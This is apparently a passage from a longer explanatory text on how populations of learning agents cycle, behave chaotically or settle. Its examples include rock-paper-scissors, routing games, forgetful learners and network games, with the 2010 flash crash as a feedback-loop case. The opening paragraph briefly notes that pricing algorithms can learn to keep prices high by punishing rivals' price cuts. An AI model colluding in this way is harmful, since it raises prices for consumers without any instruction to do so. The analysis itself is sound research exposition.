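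A closed simulation is predictable in principle, because running an exact copy with the same random numbers will give the same result. No such copy exists for a market, where firms change their software and new rivals enter. Theory can still narrow the possibilities. Economists knew that sellers could keep prices high by punishing price cuts long before any algorithm learned to do so, and they could have predicted which markets were at risk without knowing which punishment the algorithms would use. To discover strategies that no theory describes, developers can train capable agents together before release and watch what they find. Hammond and colleagues recommend more open-ended simulations of this kind and studies of how well their results match real deployments. They observe that developers still test most AI systems in isolation.

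## Cycles and chaos in learning

A population can be hard to predict even if no new strategies appear. Agents that choose between two or three familiar actions and learn by a fixed rule with no randomness can behave in ways that nobody can forecast more than a short time ahead.

A learning rule turns the agents' current strategies into their next ones. Repeated use of the rule may take the strategies to a fixed point, where they stop changing. A fixed point is attracting if strategies that start close to it move towards it, and repelling if they move away. The strategies may instead approach a limit cycle, a closed path that they then repeat. Or they may change chaotically, staying within bounds without ever repeating, while tiny differences in the starting strategies grow exponentially.

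### Randomness, ignorance and runaway feedback

Chaotic behaviour can look random even when the rule producing it involves no chance. Agents following such a rule repeat the same path whenever they start from exactly the same state, whereas agents that choose at random can take a different path each time. Chaos and randomness can also occur together, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) points out that chaos remains well defined when learning includes some noise.

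Chaos also makes behaviour hard to predict when the rules are known. Someone who can't predict a rival's prices because the rival's software is secret could solve the problem by obtaining the code. If the system is chaotic, having the code is not enough, because any small error in measuring the starting state eventually makes the forecast wrong.

In a runaway feedback loop, each step pushes the system further in the same direction until something stops it. People sometimes call this chaos because both can turn a small cause into a large effect, but the two are different. The "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010 is an example of a feedback loop. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' account in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.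 Each minute, the program tried to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, who use software to buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts. When other buyers became scarce, the traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves, according to a passage of the regulators' report reproduced by Mother Jones (2010). This raised the trading volume, which was the program's signal to sell. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

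A simplified calculation shows when such a loop makes volume grow without limit. If other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands five times in the next minute, the program adds 45% of each minute's volume to the next minute's, and volume levels off at about 18,200. If each contract changes hands 15 times, the program adds 135%, and volume grows by more than a third every minute. Volume keeps rising whenever each contract changes hands more than about 11 times. This is true whether volume starts at 10,000 or 10,001, so a forecaster who knew the rules could predict the direction without precise measurements.

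The fund's earlier behaviour suggests that the selling rule mattered. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with a program that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took five hours to sell. The program used on 6 May sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, roughly eleven times as fast. This is only one comparison, and the market was already unusually volatile that day.

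The role of the high-frequency traders is less clear. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every transaction in these futures on 6 May and the three days before. They found no significant change in how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices as the market fell. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. High-frequency traders tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On those three earlier days, they accounted for 34% of purchases that accepted a seller's asking price, but 58% of the last such purchases before that price rose.

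In a 2011 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 version, they wrote that the traders contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version focuses on the narrower finding that the traders' trading pattern did not change. These conclusions are compatible, because a program that behaves as usual can still worsen a crash when the market around it has changed.

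The exchange automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices then stabilised. By 3:08 p.m. they were almost back to their earlier level. A pause can end a feedback loop by cutting off the signal that drives it, but freezing every agent in a chaotic system would only delay the same path by the length of the pause.

### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors shows how learning can produce cycles. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose Ann and Bob both learn by raising the probability of moves that have done well. If Ann plays too much rock, Bob learns to play more paper. Ann then learns to play more scissors, Bob responds with more rock, and so on.

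If the learning steps are very small, each player's probabilities follow the replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the other player's current strategy. As in the example of senders and receivers, one quantity stays constant, which here is the product of all six probabilities. At the Nash equilibrium every probability is one third, so the product is 1/729, or about 0.00137. If Ann starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors while Bob plays each move a third of the time, the product is about 0.00116 and stays there, so they circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Players who start elsewhere follow a different path and don't approach this one, so it is not a limit cycle.

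People also cycle when they play rock-paper-scissors. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), participants played randomly matched opponents over many rounds. The mix of moves in the group kept cycling, contrary to the prediction that everyone would choose at random. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 played 100 rounds with different rewards for winning. The Nash equilibrium was the same in every case, but groups strayed further from it when a win was worth only slightly more than a tie, as evolutionary theory predicts.

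Economists have argued that players who think about one another's reasoning will stop cycling. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) tested this with a game like rock-paper-scissors but with more choices, which rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups settled into stable cycles. Participants reasoned roughly two steps ahead, which drove the cycles by making them all change their choices together.

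### Chaos between two learners

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, changed only the payoff for a tie, so that one player gains a small amount from every tie and the other loses the same amount. They compare this to two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. Viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, and if both broadcasters show the same type of programme, one has the better version.

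In equilibrium, each player still chooses each move one third of the time, and one player's gain is still the other's loss. But the learning process can now be chaotic. Sato and colleagues measured the chaos with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. If the exponent is 0.05, a small difference grows by about 5% per unit of time and doubles in about 14 units.

They started one player at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and the other at 50% rock with varying percentages of paper. The table converts their exponents into the time a small difference takes to double. A dash means the path was regular.

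| Second player's starting mix (rock, paper, scissors) | Tie worth 0 | Tie worth 0.25 | Tie worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 1%, 49% | – | 14 | 11 |
| 50%, 2%, 48% | – | 20 | 20 |
| 50%, 3%, 47% | – | 42 | 25 |
| 50%, 4%, 46% | – | – | 57 |
| 50%, 5%, 45% | – | – | – |

With a tie worth 0.5, moving one percentage point of starting probability from scissors to paper is enough to turn chaotic learning into regular learning. Elsewhere, chaotic and regular starting points are even more closely mixed. Sato and colleagues explain that there is a regular path arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so an observer with imperfect measurements may not be able to tell which kind the players are on.

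If the tie payoffs don't cancel out, the players can drift towards playing only rock, then only paper, then only scissors. They stay near each move for longer each time, so an observer might conclude during one of these stays that they had settled. With some tie payoffs, the lengths of the stays are also irregular.

Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos. If one player's learning is regular, an opponent can predict it and win more often, which gives the first player a reason to change. The regular cycles that Frey and Goldstone observed don't refute this, since people who reason only two steps ahead may not be sophisticated enough. But the conjecture is hard to test in the laboratory. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* acknowledges that critics may doubt whether real people learn by such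 rules, and that players would probably change how they learn during the game.

### Two routes to work

Learning can become chaotic even when agents have only two actions and no conflicting interests. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population that repeatedly chooses between two routes. Suppose each percent of commuters using the first route adds 0.7 minutes to its travel time, and each percent using the second adds 0.3 minutes. Both routes take 21 minutes when 30% of commuters use the first. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives the lowest average travel time. The routing game is a potential game, a class in which many learning rules converge to equilibrium.

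The commuters learn by multiplicative weights update, a standard method in machine learning that makes an action less likely in proportion to an exponential of its cost. Let x be the share of commuters on the first route and b its equilibrium share, here 0.3. The rule takes a simple form if the share is expressed as log(x/(1 − x)), known as its log-odds. Each day,

new log-odds = old log-odds − a(x − b),

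where a measures how strongly the whole population reacts. It rises with the number of commuters, because more traffic means bigger delays, and with the speed at which each commuter learns.

Suppose that 40% take the first route on the first day and a is 8. The log-odds start at −0.41 and fall by 8 × 0.1 to −1.21, which is a share of 23%. This overshoots the equilibrium, so the share rises the next day. The table continues the calculation for three values of a. The last column repeats a = 16 with a starting share of 40.1%.

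| Day | a = 8 | a = 12 | a = 16 | a = 16, other start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 49.7% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 32.0% | 55.1% | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| 6 | 30.9% | 52.8% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 6.8% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 54.1% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
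| 9 | 29.7% | 6.1% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 30.2% | 53.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 11 | 29.9% | 6.5% | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| 12 | 30.1% | 53.8% | 38.0% | 11.5% |
| 13 | 29.9% | 6.3% | 14.6% | 71.5% |
| 14 | 30.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 0.3% |

With a = 8, the share settles at 30%. With a = 12, it approaches a two-day cycle between about 54% and 6%. With a = 16, it shows no repeating pattern, and by day 12 the two starting points lead to very different traffic.

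Whether the population settles or cycles depends on how far it overshoots the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, one day's learning multiplies the deviation from it by 1 − ab(1 − b). With b = 0.3, this factor is −0.68 for a = 8, so each deviation is on the opposite side from the last and about a third smaller. For a = 12 the factor is −1.52, so each deviation is again on the opposite side but about 50% larger. The equilibrium is attracting as long as a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is about 9.5 here. Above that value it is still a Nash equilibrium, but the commuters move away from it unless they start exactly there.

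At higher values of a, the behaviour depends on whether the equilibrium is an even split. If it is (b = 0.5), Chotibut and colleagues prove that nearly all starting points lead to a two-day cycle for every a above 8. For any other b, chaos appears when a is large enough. With b = 0.3, the two-day cycle gives way to a four-day cycle at about a = 12.9, and the cycle length keeps doubling as a increases until chaos begins.

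The lopsided equilibrium makes simple alternation harder to sustain. The share on the first route can rise 70 percentage points above 30% but can fall only 30 points below it. After a day with 71% on that route, a single day below 30% can't balance the excess, so the recovery takes longer and its length varies.

Chotibut and colleagues prove chaos in the sense defined by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. This requires a very large set of starting points where the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. These starting points may still be so rare that a population is unlikely to begin at one. With a = 20, for instance, the system is chaotic in this sense, yet almost every starting point leads to a three-day cycle of less than 0.01%, 2.9% and 87.1%. A proof of this kind of chaos therefore does not show that the behaviour an observer is likely to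 see is unpredictable. Increasing a can also make the behaviour regular again.

All this requires agents to learn in separate rounds. If the share changed continuously, it would stop when it reached 30% instead of overshooting. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, found the same contrast in two-action games where agents do better by choosing differently from others. Agents who imitate more successful ones can behave chaotically if they revise their choices in large enough steps. Slower adjustment can therefore make a population easier to predict even if the game stays the same.

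Values of a above the threshold may be realistic. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) note that experiments with people often find strong reactions to past payoffs, sometimes with values in double digits. These estimates depend on the game and the units of payoff, so they can't show that real commuters would behave chaotically. The model also assumes that everyone starts with the same habits and learns at the same speed.

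Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, dropped that last assumption. They proved that if the two routes have different cost functions, chaos still appears when all types of agent learn fast enough. In a simulation of 999 types with different learning speeds and starting habits, the types still behaved erratically after 20,000 rounds.

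### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Better measurement helps little when small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every ten rounds and a forecast is useful until it is wrong by 10 percentage points. If an analyst measures the starting share to within 0.1 points, the error reaches that limit after growing a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings, or about 66 rounds. Measuring the starting share a thousand times more accurately adds about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast stays useful for only about a hundred more rounds. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another hundred.

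In the commuting example with a = 16, errors grow by about 50% a day on average over the first 30 days, so they double in less than two days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 17 days. The two starting points in the table differ by 0.1 percentage points, or one commuter in a population of 1,000. To forecast day 13, an analyst would need to know the starting choices in that population to within less than one commuter.

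Short-term forecasts are still possible, because the two columns differ by less than two points up to day 6. If the population follows an attracting cycle, errors shrink, so an analyst who knows the current day of the cycle can forecast any later day, provided the rules stay the same until then.

These cases can be hard to tell apart using a record of past behaviour. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) reports simulations of learning in games with random payoffs in which a long period that looked chaotic sometimes ended suddenly at a fixed point. An analyst who correctly judged such a system unpredictable during that period might wrongly expect it to stay that way.

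### Which averages remain predictable

One reply to all this is that a road planner may need only averages, which can stay predictable, as the average share of false messages did in the signalling example. The average share of commuters on each route is predictable too, and the update formula shows why. Each day's change in the log-odds is −a(x − b), so when these changes are added up over T days,

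average share − b = (first log-odds − last log-odds) ÷ (aT).

The log-odds stay within fixed limits because an almost empty route is fast and attracts commuters again. The numerator therefore stays bounded while the denominator keeps growing, so the average share tends to b. With a = 16 and a start at 40%, the average is 32.0% over the 15 days in the table and 29.7% over the first 30 days. After 100 days it must be within half a point of 30%, even though nobody could forecast the share on day 100 itself.

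The average travel time on each route also tends to its equilibrium value of 21 minutes, but the average commuter's journey takes longer. In the two-day cycle with a = 12, the first route takes about 38 minutes on days when 54% of commuters use it and 4 minutes on days when 6% do. These times average 21 minutes, but far more commuters experience the 38-minute journey.

On any day, the average commuter's time is 21 + 100(x − b)² minutes. The squared term is never negative, so days above and below the equilibrium don't cancel out. The average commute is 26.6 minutes in the two-day cycle and about 27.1 minutes over the first 30 days with a = 16. The three-day cycle at a = 20 averages 37.3 minutes, although it is perfectly predictable. If the equilibrium is an even split, Chotibut and colleagues show that the average travel time can approach twice the equilibrium time, the worst possible, as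 nearly everyone moves back and forth between the routes together.

Averages for groups are also less reliable than the overall average. In the model with different learning speeds, Bielawski and colleagues proved that the average share for the whole population still tends to its equilibrium value. But in an example with a slow and a fast type, each type's average settled at a different value, and these values changed with the overall speed of learning. A planner could use the equilibrium to predict the average traffic on each road, but not how much of it would come from each type.

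In the zero-sum game that Sato and colleagues studied, by contrast, each player's average payoff equals its equilibrium value even when learning is chaotic. The payoff varies more from round to round, so a player who dislikes risk would still prefer the equilibrium. Whether chaos lowers average payoffs thus depends on the game, and in these two examples it lowers them for the agents whose interests are aligned.

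### What no-regret learning guarantees

A more general result about averages uses regret, which is the difference between an agent's average loss and the average loss it would have had by always choosing the best single action, given what the others did. With a no-regret learning rule, this difference falls to zero or below over time, even against hostile opponents.

The commuters in the two-day cycle don't meet this standard. Someone who took the same route every day would average 21 minutes, while the commuters average 26.6, so each has a regret of 5.6 minutes a day. Multiplicative weights update guarantees no regret only if agents keep reducing their learning speed, but these commuters keep theirs fixed.

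When every agent has no regret, their average play, meaning how often each combination of actions occurs over the whole history, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others played as before. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. Because the result covers only average play, the agents' current strategies can keep changing for ever.

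How much we can infer about behaviour from this depends on the game. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's average payoff tends to its equilibrium value, and the frequencies of their moves approach equilibrium frequencies. Bielawski and colleagues explain that in congestion games with very many small agents, no-regret learning implies that play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost all rounds.

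In other games, the guarantee rules out much less. Suppose that two delivery robots repeatedly choose between two doors, and each earns 1 if they choose different doors and 0 if they collide. Whatever one robot did, the other could have earned 1 in at least half the rounds by sticking to one of the doors. Robots with no regret must therefore avoid each other in at least half the rounds on average. But their collision rate could be anything from zero to one half, and an analyst who knew only the payoffs and that both robots had no regret could not narrow it further.

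The guarantee may also take a long time to become useful. Suppose the commuters reduce their learning speed in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days, a common choice. If *a* starts at 950, it takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to fall to the threshold of 9.5, and the equilibrium remains repelling until then. Chotibut and colleagues add that the system can remain chaotic forever if the population grows as fast as each commuter's learning slows.

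## Conditions that make the dynamics hard to predict

The commuters gave old and recent delays equal weight and chose between only two routes. Many agents discount old experience, and some choose among dozens of actions. Whether their learning settles depends on how fast they forget, how much their payoffs conflict and how many of them interact.

### A learning rule with memory loss

Researchers often study these conditions with experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed in 1999. It matches how people learn simple games reasonably well. An agent keeps a score for each action, known as its attraction. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, use a simplified version of the rule. After each round, the agent updates the attraction Qᵢ of every action i:

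Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + πᵢ(t),

where πᵢ(t) is the average payoff of action i against the other agents' current strategies. The agent then chooses action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(βQₖ).

The first parameter, α, is memory loss. If α is 0, the agent weights all its experience equally, as the commuters did, and if α is 1, it counts only the last round. A payoff loses half its weight in six or seven rounds when α is 0.1, and in about 69 rounds when α is 0.01. The second parameter, β, is the intensity of choice. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with a very high β nearly always takes the action with the highest attraction.

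Suppose two such agents repeatedly play the single-round version of the running game, learning only which of the two moves to prefer. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Each round therefore adds 1 to the gap between the two attractions, while forgetting removes a fraction α of it, so the gap levels off at 1/α. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, both agents end up defecting 62% of the time. With α = 0.01, they defect 99.3% of the time. The final state depends only on the ratio α/β, and it can be far from the Nash equilibrium when agents forget quickly. In this game, forgetting quickly gives the agents higher payoffs, with an average of 0.76 each per round at α = 0.1 and 0.01 at α = 0.01.

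### Random games as typical games

This game is easy to learn because one move is always better. Galla and Farmer studied complicated games, where each player has many moves and the best one keeps changing. A single game would reveal little about the others, so they generated games at random. They gave two players 50 actions each, drew a payoff for each player in each of the 2,500 outcomes, and kept these payoffs fixed while the players learned.

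The parameter Γ (gamma) sets how far the players' payoffs conflict. In a two-player game, it is the correlation between their payoffs. At −1, one player's gain is always the other's loss. At 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at 1 they are identical. Sanders and colleagues extended the method to games with any number of players p, where the correlation between any two players' payoffs is Γ/(p − 1). Γ then ranges from −1, where all the payoffs sum to zero, to p − 1, where every player gets the same payoff.

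The two studies together give a rough map of what to expect.

| | Payoffs conflict (Γ below 0) | Payoffs agree (Γ above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast forgetting (high α/β)** | One fixed point | One fixed point |
| **Long memory (low α/β)** | Chaos, with limit cycles near the boundary | Many fixed points |
| **More players** | The chaotic region grows | The region with many fixed points grows |

Sanders and colleagues describe memory loss as a damping force that pulls agents towards choosing all actions equally often. An attraction cannot exceed the largest payoff divided by α, so agents that forget quickly never favour one action strongly. Their strategies change little as they learn, so the other agents have little to react to.

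When agents have long memories, small differences in payoff accumulate until the agents strongly prefer certain actions. If their payoffs conflict, one agent's success gives another a reason to change, and the first must then change again. Agents whose payoffs agree may happen to find a good combination of actions, and they then reinforce one another's choices and keep to that combination.

Sanders and colleagues illustrate the conflicting case with three players who have 20 actions each, Γ = −0.5 and β = 0.05.

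| Memory loss α | α/β | Rounds in which experience loses half its weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.6 | Settles at a fixed point |
| 0.038 | 0.76 | 17.9 | Limit cycle |
| 0.037 | 0.74 | 18.4 | Low-dimensional chaos |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 69 | High-dimensional chaos |

In this game, a difference of half a round in the time past experience takes to lose half its weight separates a repeating pattern from a chaotic one. The exact values would differ in another random game, because two games with the same settings can behave differently near the boundary.

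The dimension of chaos is roughly the number of independent quantities that describe the motion, and it determines whether past behaviour helps with forecasting. In low-dimensional chaos, an observer can search the record for a moment that resembles the present and see what followed. When the dimension is high, close matches are too rare for any realistic amount of data to contain enough of them. In the last row of the table, the probability of a single action can vary by a factor of 10²⁰.

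A calm period is also poor evidence that agents have settled. Both studies found that, in the chaotic region, the players' total payoff changes in bursts separated by periods of relative calm, much as prices do in financial markets.

### More players

Sanders and colleagues calculated that, in games with very many actions and unrelated payoffs, learning settles at a unique fixed point only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718.

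| Players | Smallest α/β at which learning settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

With many players, the boundary between predictable and unpredictable dynamics is nearly the same however strongly the players' payoffs conflict. As the number of players grows without limit, the predictable region shrinks towards nothing, and no fixed amount of forgetting is enough to keep the dynamics predictable.

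Simulations support this only for small groups, because ten players with ten actions each would need 100 billion random payoffs. The systematic tests covered two players with 50 actions each, three with 12, four with six and five with four. The calculated boundary fitted the two-player games well and the five-player games less well. Sanders and colleagues counted a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat within 500,000 steps, so a few of these runs might have settled later.

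The result also depends on how the comparison scales β. An action's expected payoff is an average over everything the other players might do, so adding players makes the expected payoffs of different actions more similar. Sanders and colleagues offset this by raising β with the size of the game. With 20 actions per player, a β of 0.05 in their units corresponds to an ordinary β of 1 for three players and 0.22 for two.

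If agents kept the same ordinary β as others joined, the boundary would move the other way. With 20 actions and unrelated payoffs of the same spread, the boundary would fall from an α/β of about 0.37 with two players to 0.12 with three. A larger group is therefore harder to predict only if its members stay sensitive to the differences between actions as those differences shrink.

The effect of a third player is clearest in zero-sum games. With two players and small learning steps, any memory loss makes learning settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, forgetting pulls Ann and Bob slightly towards equal use of the three moves, so their circle around the equilibrium shrinks. Sanders and colleagues found that with three or more players, learning was chaotic over a range of α/β, even though the payoffs still summed to zero. One likely reason is that the conflict between any two players is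 weaker. The correlation between their payoffs is −0.5 in a three-player zero-sum game and only −0.11 in a ten-player one.

### A calm path to one of many end states

When agents' payoffs agree and their memories are long, forecasts can fail even without chaos. In the earlier example, two delivery robots earn 1 each if they choose different doors and nothing if they collide. If they learn by experience-weighted attraction and α/β is above 0.5, there is one fixed point, where each robot uses each door half the time. This outcome is easy to predict, but the robots collide in half of all rounds.

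Below 0.5, there are two stable fixed points. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, each robot ends up using its own door 98% of the time, and they collide in 4% of rounds. If one robot starts by choosing the left door 51% of the time and the other 50%, the first chooses it 90% of the time after about 54 rounds. If the first robot starts at 49%, it ends up mostly using the right-hand door instead. A single lucky delivery early on could cause this difference.

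A tiny difference grows both in this case and in a chaotic system. But with the robots, the growth stops once they have divided the doors, and anyone who observes them after 60 rounds can forecast their behaviour from then on. In a chaotic system, each new observation extends the forecast only a little. A designer can also choose the robots' final state by assigning each a door at the start, whereas choosing the starting point of a chaotic system controls only the first few rounds.

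Assigning doors matters more in larger groups. Ten robots can divide ten doors among themselves in more than 3.6 million ways.

### Forgetful commuters

The random games assume that agents learn in small steps. The commuters reacted so strongly that they overshot the equilibrium, and forgetting affects them differently. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski and colleagues add memory loss to the same model:

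new log-odds = (1 − α) × old log-odds − a(x − b).

As before, b is the equilibrium share of commuters on the first route and a is the strength of the population's reaction. With b = 0.4 and no memory loss (α = 0), traffic becomes chaotic as a rises. With α = 0.25, chaos begins only at a much higher a, and with α = 0.5, traffic gets no more complex than a two-day cycle. More generally, when a is very large, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle if b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α), and chaos occurs if b lies outside that range.

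In the earlier example, b was 0.3, so α must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. If α is 0.6 and a is 16, traffic settles into a cycle in which 84% of commuters take the first route one day and almost nobody does the next. Without forgetting, traffic was chaotic at this value of a.

This makes traffic predictable but slower. The average journey takes about 40 minutes, compared with about 27 over the first 30 days of chaotic traffic and 21 at the Nash equilibrium. The long-run average share on the first route also rises from 30% to 42%, so the equilibrium no longer predicts even the average.

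Memory loss prevents chaos in this game but does not restore stability. With α = 0.6, the commuters settle at their fixed point only when a is below about 6.1, compared with about 9.5 without memory loss. Old log-odds keep the population near its previous choice, which offsets part of the overshoot, and memory loss weakens this effect.

### Who interacts with whom

In the random games, every player can affect every other. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) instead studies agents that each play a separate two-player game with every neighbour on a network and add up the payoffs. The agents use a form of Q-learning with an exploration rate T. At a fixed point, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff ÷ T), so agents with a higher T try actions that seem worse more often.

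When learning steps are small, T has exactly the same effect as α/β. In experience-weighted attraction, the attraction of an action with constant payoff π settles at π/α, and the agent then chooses that action with probability proportional to exp(βπ/α).

Hussain and colleagues proved that learning settles at a single fixed point if the amount of exploration, T, is high enough. The required T depends on the game and on the connections between agents. The table applies their conditions to a game related to rock-paper-scissors in which some learning rules are known to cycle. The values of T in the table are sufficient, but lower values may be enough.

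| Network | Sufficient T for 15 agents | Sufficient T for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, where each agent has two neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Star, where one agent is connected to all the others | 3.7 | 31.6 |
| Every agent connected to every other | 14 | 999 |

An agent's payoffs change when its neighbours change their behaviour, so an agent with more neighbours needs to explore more to keep these changes from driving its own behaviour. In simulations, the exploration required did not depend on the number of agents when they were connected in a ring, but rose in proportion to that number when every agent was connected to every other. The number of agents alone therefore does not reliably predict whether a group will settle.

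If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive amount of exploration is enough for learning to converge, however many agents there are. This result does not cover the zero-sum games with three or more players in which Sanders and colleagues found chaos, because a player's payoff in those games depends on the whole combination of actions, and no pair of players has a zero-sum game of its own. An analyst therefore needs to know whether payoffs cancel within each pair or only across the group.

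### Learning by comparison with others

Agents can also learn by comparing their payoffs with those of others. Under one common rule, an agent looks at a randomly chosen agent and, if that agent is earning more, copies its action with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. If there are two actions and agents do better by choosing differently from others, large steps make the population overshoot the equilibrium, as the commuters did.

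In *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, Bielawski and colleagues proved that when the equilibrium is an even split, every imitation rule that treats the two actions symmetrically becomes chaotic if the steps are large enough. The commuters' behaviour, by contrast, did not become chaotic when the equilibrium was an even split, so a condition that makes one learning rule predictable may not make another predictable.

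Agents that consider every available action, including those nobody is using, can also become chaotic. The evidence is weaker here because the proof relies on specially constructed rules that the researchers concede may be artificial. The proofs for imitation also do not show how many starting points lead to visible chaos.

### Do these results apply to real agents?

The map describes what usually happens in large random games with a given correlation, so it can mislead about a real game, which may have a structure that random games almost never have. In the running game, for example, the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four outcomes is −0.6. At that correlation and with long memories, Galla and Farmer found the highest-dimensional chaos in their 50-action games. Yet agents that learn the running game move by move always settle, because defection earns more whatever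 the other player does.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, test this structure directly by starting from any move and finding the other player's best reply, then the best reply to that, and so on. The sequence stops at mutual defection in the running game but cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. They found that such cycles predict when learning fails to converge and dominate in complicated, competitive games. They too used random payoffs, though with constraints that may represent features of real games.

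In their study, the cycles predicted failure for six different learning algorithms, which also helps to answer the objection that real agents don't learn by experience-weighted attraction. For people, pooled data from experiments give an α/β of about 0.03, which would put many games in or near the chaotic region. But the estimates vary widely between games, and the experiments used games with only a few moves. As Frey and Goldstone point out, people also think about one another's reasoning, which most learning models leave out.

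Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method, because high-dimensional chaos would leave no patterns for any learner to use. But the published abstract of *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013) limits its claim about unpredictability to "at least for some learning algorithms".

Random choices can also cause fluctuations that look the same as high-dimensional chaos. The update formula uses average payoffs, as if agents played a great many rounds before each adjustment. Real agents learn from individual moves, so even a group at a fixed point keeps fluctuating. In a simulation, a researcher can distinguish this noise from chaos by lengthening the time between updates, which shrinks fluctuations around a fixed point but not chaotic ones.

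Noise doesn't seem to make the dynamics much easier to predict. According to Sanders and colleagues, Galla and Farmer found no dramatic differences between learning with and without noise. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make complex behaviour more common, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* reports that its results for two-action games also hold with some randomness. Noise matters most for prediction when there are many fixed points, because it can determine which one the agents reach and may later push them to another.

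### What a designer can measure or change

Developers can set the memory loss, exploration and learning speed of simple learning agents directly. For other agents, they can estimate these quantities in a test where everyone else's strategy stays fixed. If they raise the payoff of one action by 1 for a single round, the log-odds of choosing it rise by β, and this effect shrinks by a fraction α each round. If half the effect remains after six or seven rounds, α is about 0.1. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the agent learns by something like this rule.

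Whoever runs the marketplace or road network can influence conditions that no single developer controls. They can limit how many others each agent deals with, for example by arranging the agents in a ring where each deals only with its neighbours, though this may also prevent useful exchanges. They can also let only a tenth of the agents revise their choices in each round, so that a population of agents that imitate each other changes a tenth as much per round.

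They can also change the payoffs. Suppose that forgetful commuters with α = 0.5 react very strongly to delays. Their equilibrium share on the first route is 30%, just outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3 in which a two-day cycle replaces chaos. If the second route had a toll that commuters considered as bad as a ten-minute delay, the equilibrium share on the first route would rise to 40%, inside that range. Traffic would still alternate, but a planner could predict it.

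Hussain and colleagues propose a procedure for a central operator to set each agent's exploration rate. The operator starts with enough exploration for learning to settle, then finds the agent that could gain most by changing its strategy and lowers that agent's rate. The operator repeats this until learning no longer settles, then keeps the last stable result. In tests on 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, the procedure generally brought agents closer to a Nash equilibrium.

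Competing developers might not accept such a scheme. With T = 2 in the running game, each agent defects 62% of the time, and either could gain 0.38 a round by giving up exploration and always defecting. If both did so, each would earn 0 a round instead of 0.76.

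## What happens in populations of language-model agents

The learning rules studied so far assume that an agent keeps a running score for each action. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, normally doesn't keep one. Its parameters stay the same while it plays, so it can react only to the text it receives, such as the rules, its instructions and the record of earlier moves. A population of these agents can still change if people replace the ones that do badly, and several research groups have simulated this in experiments.

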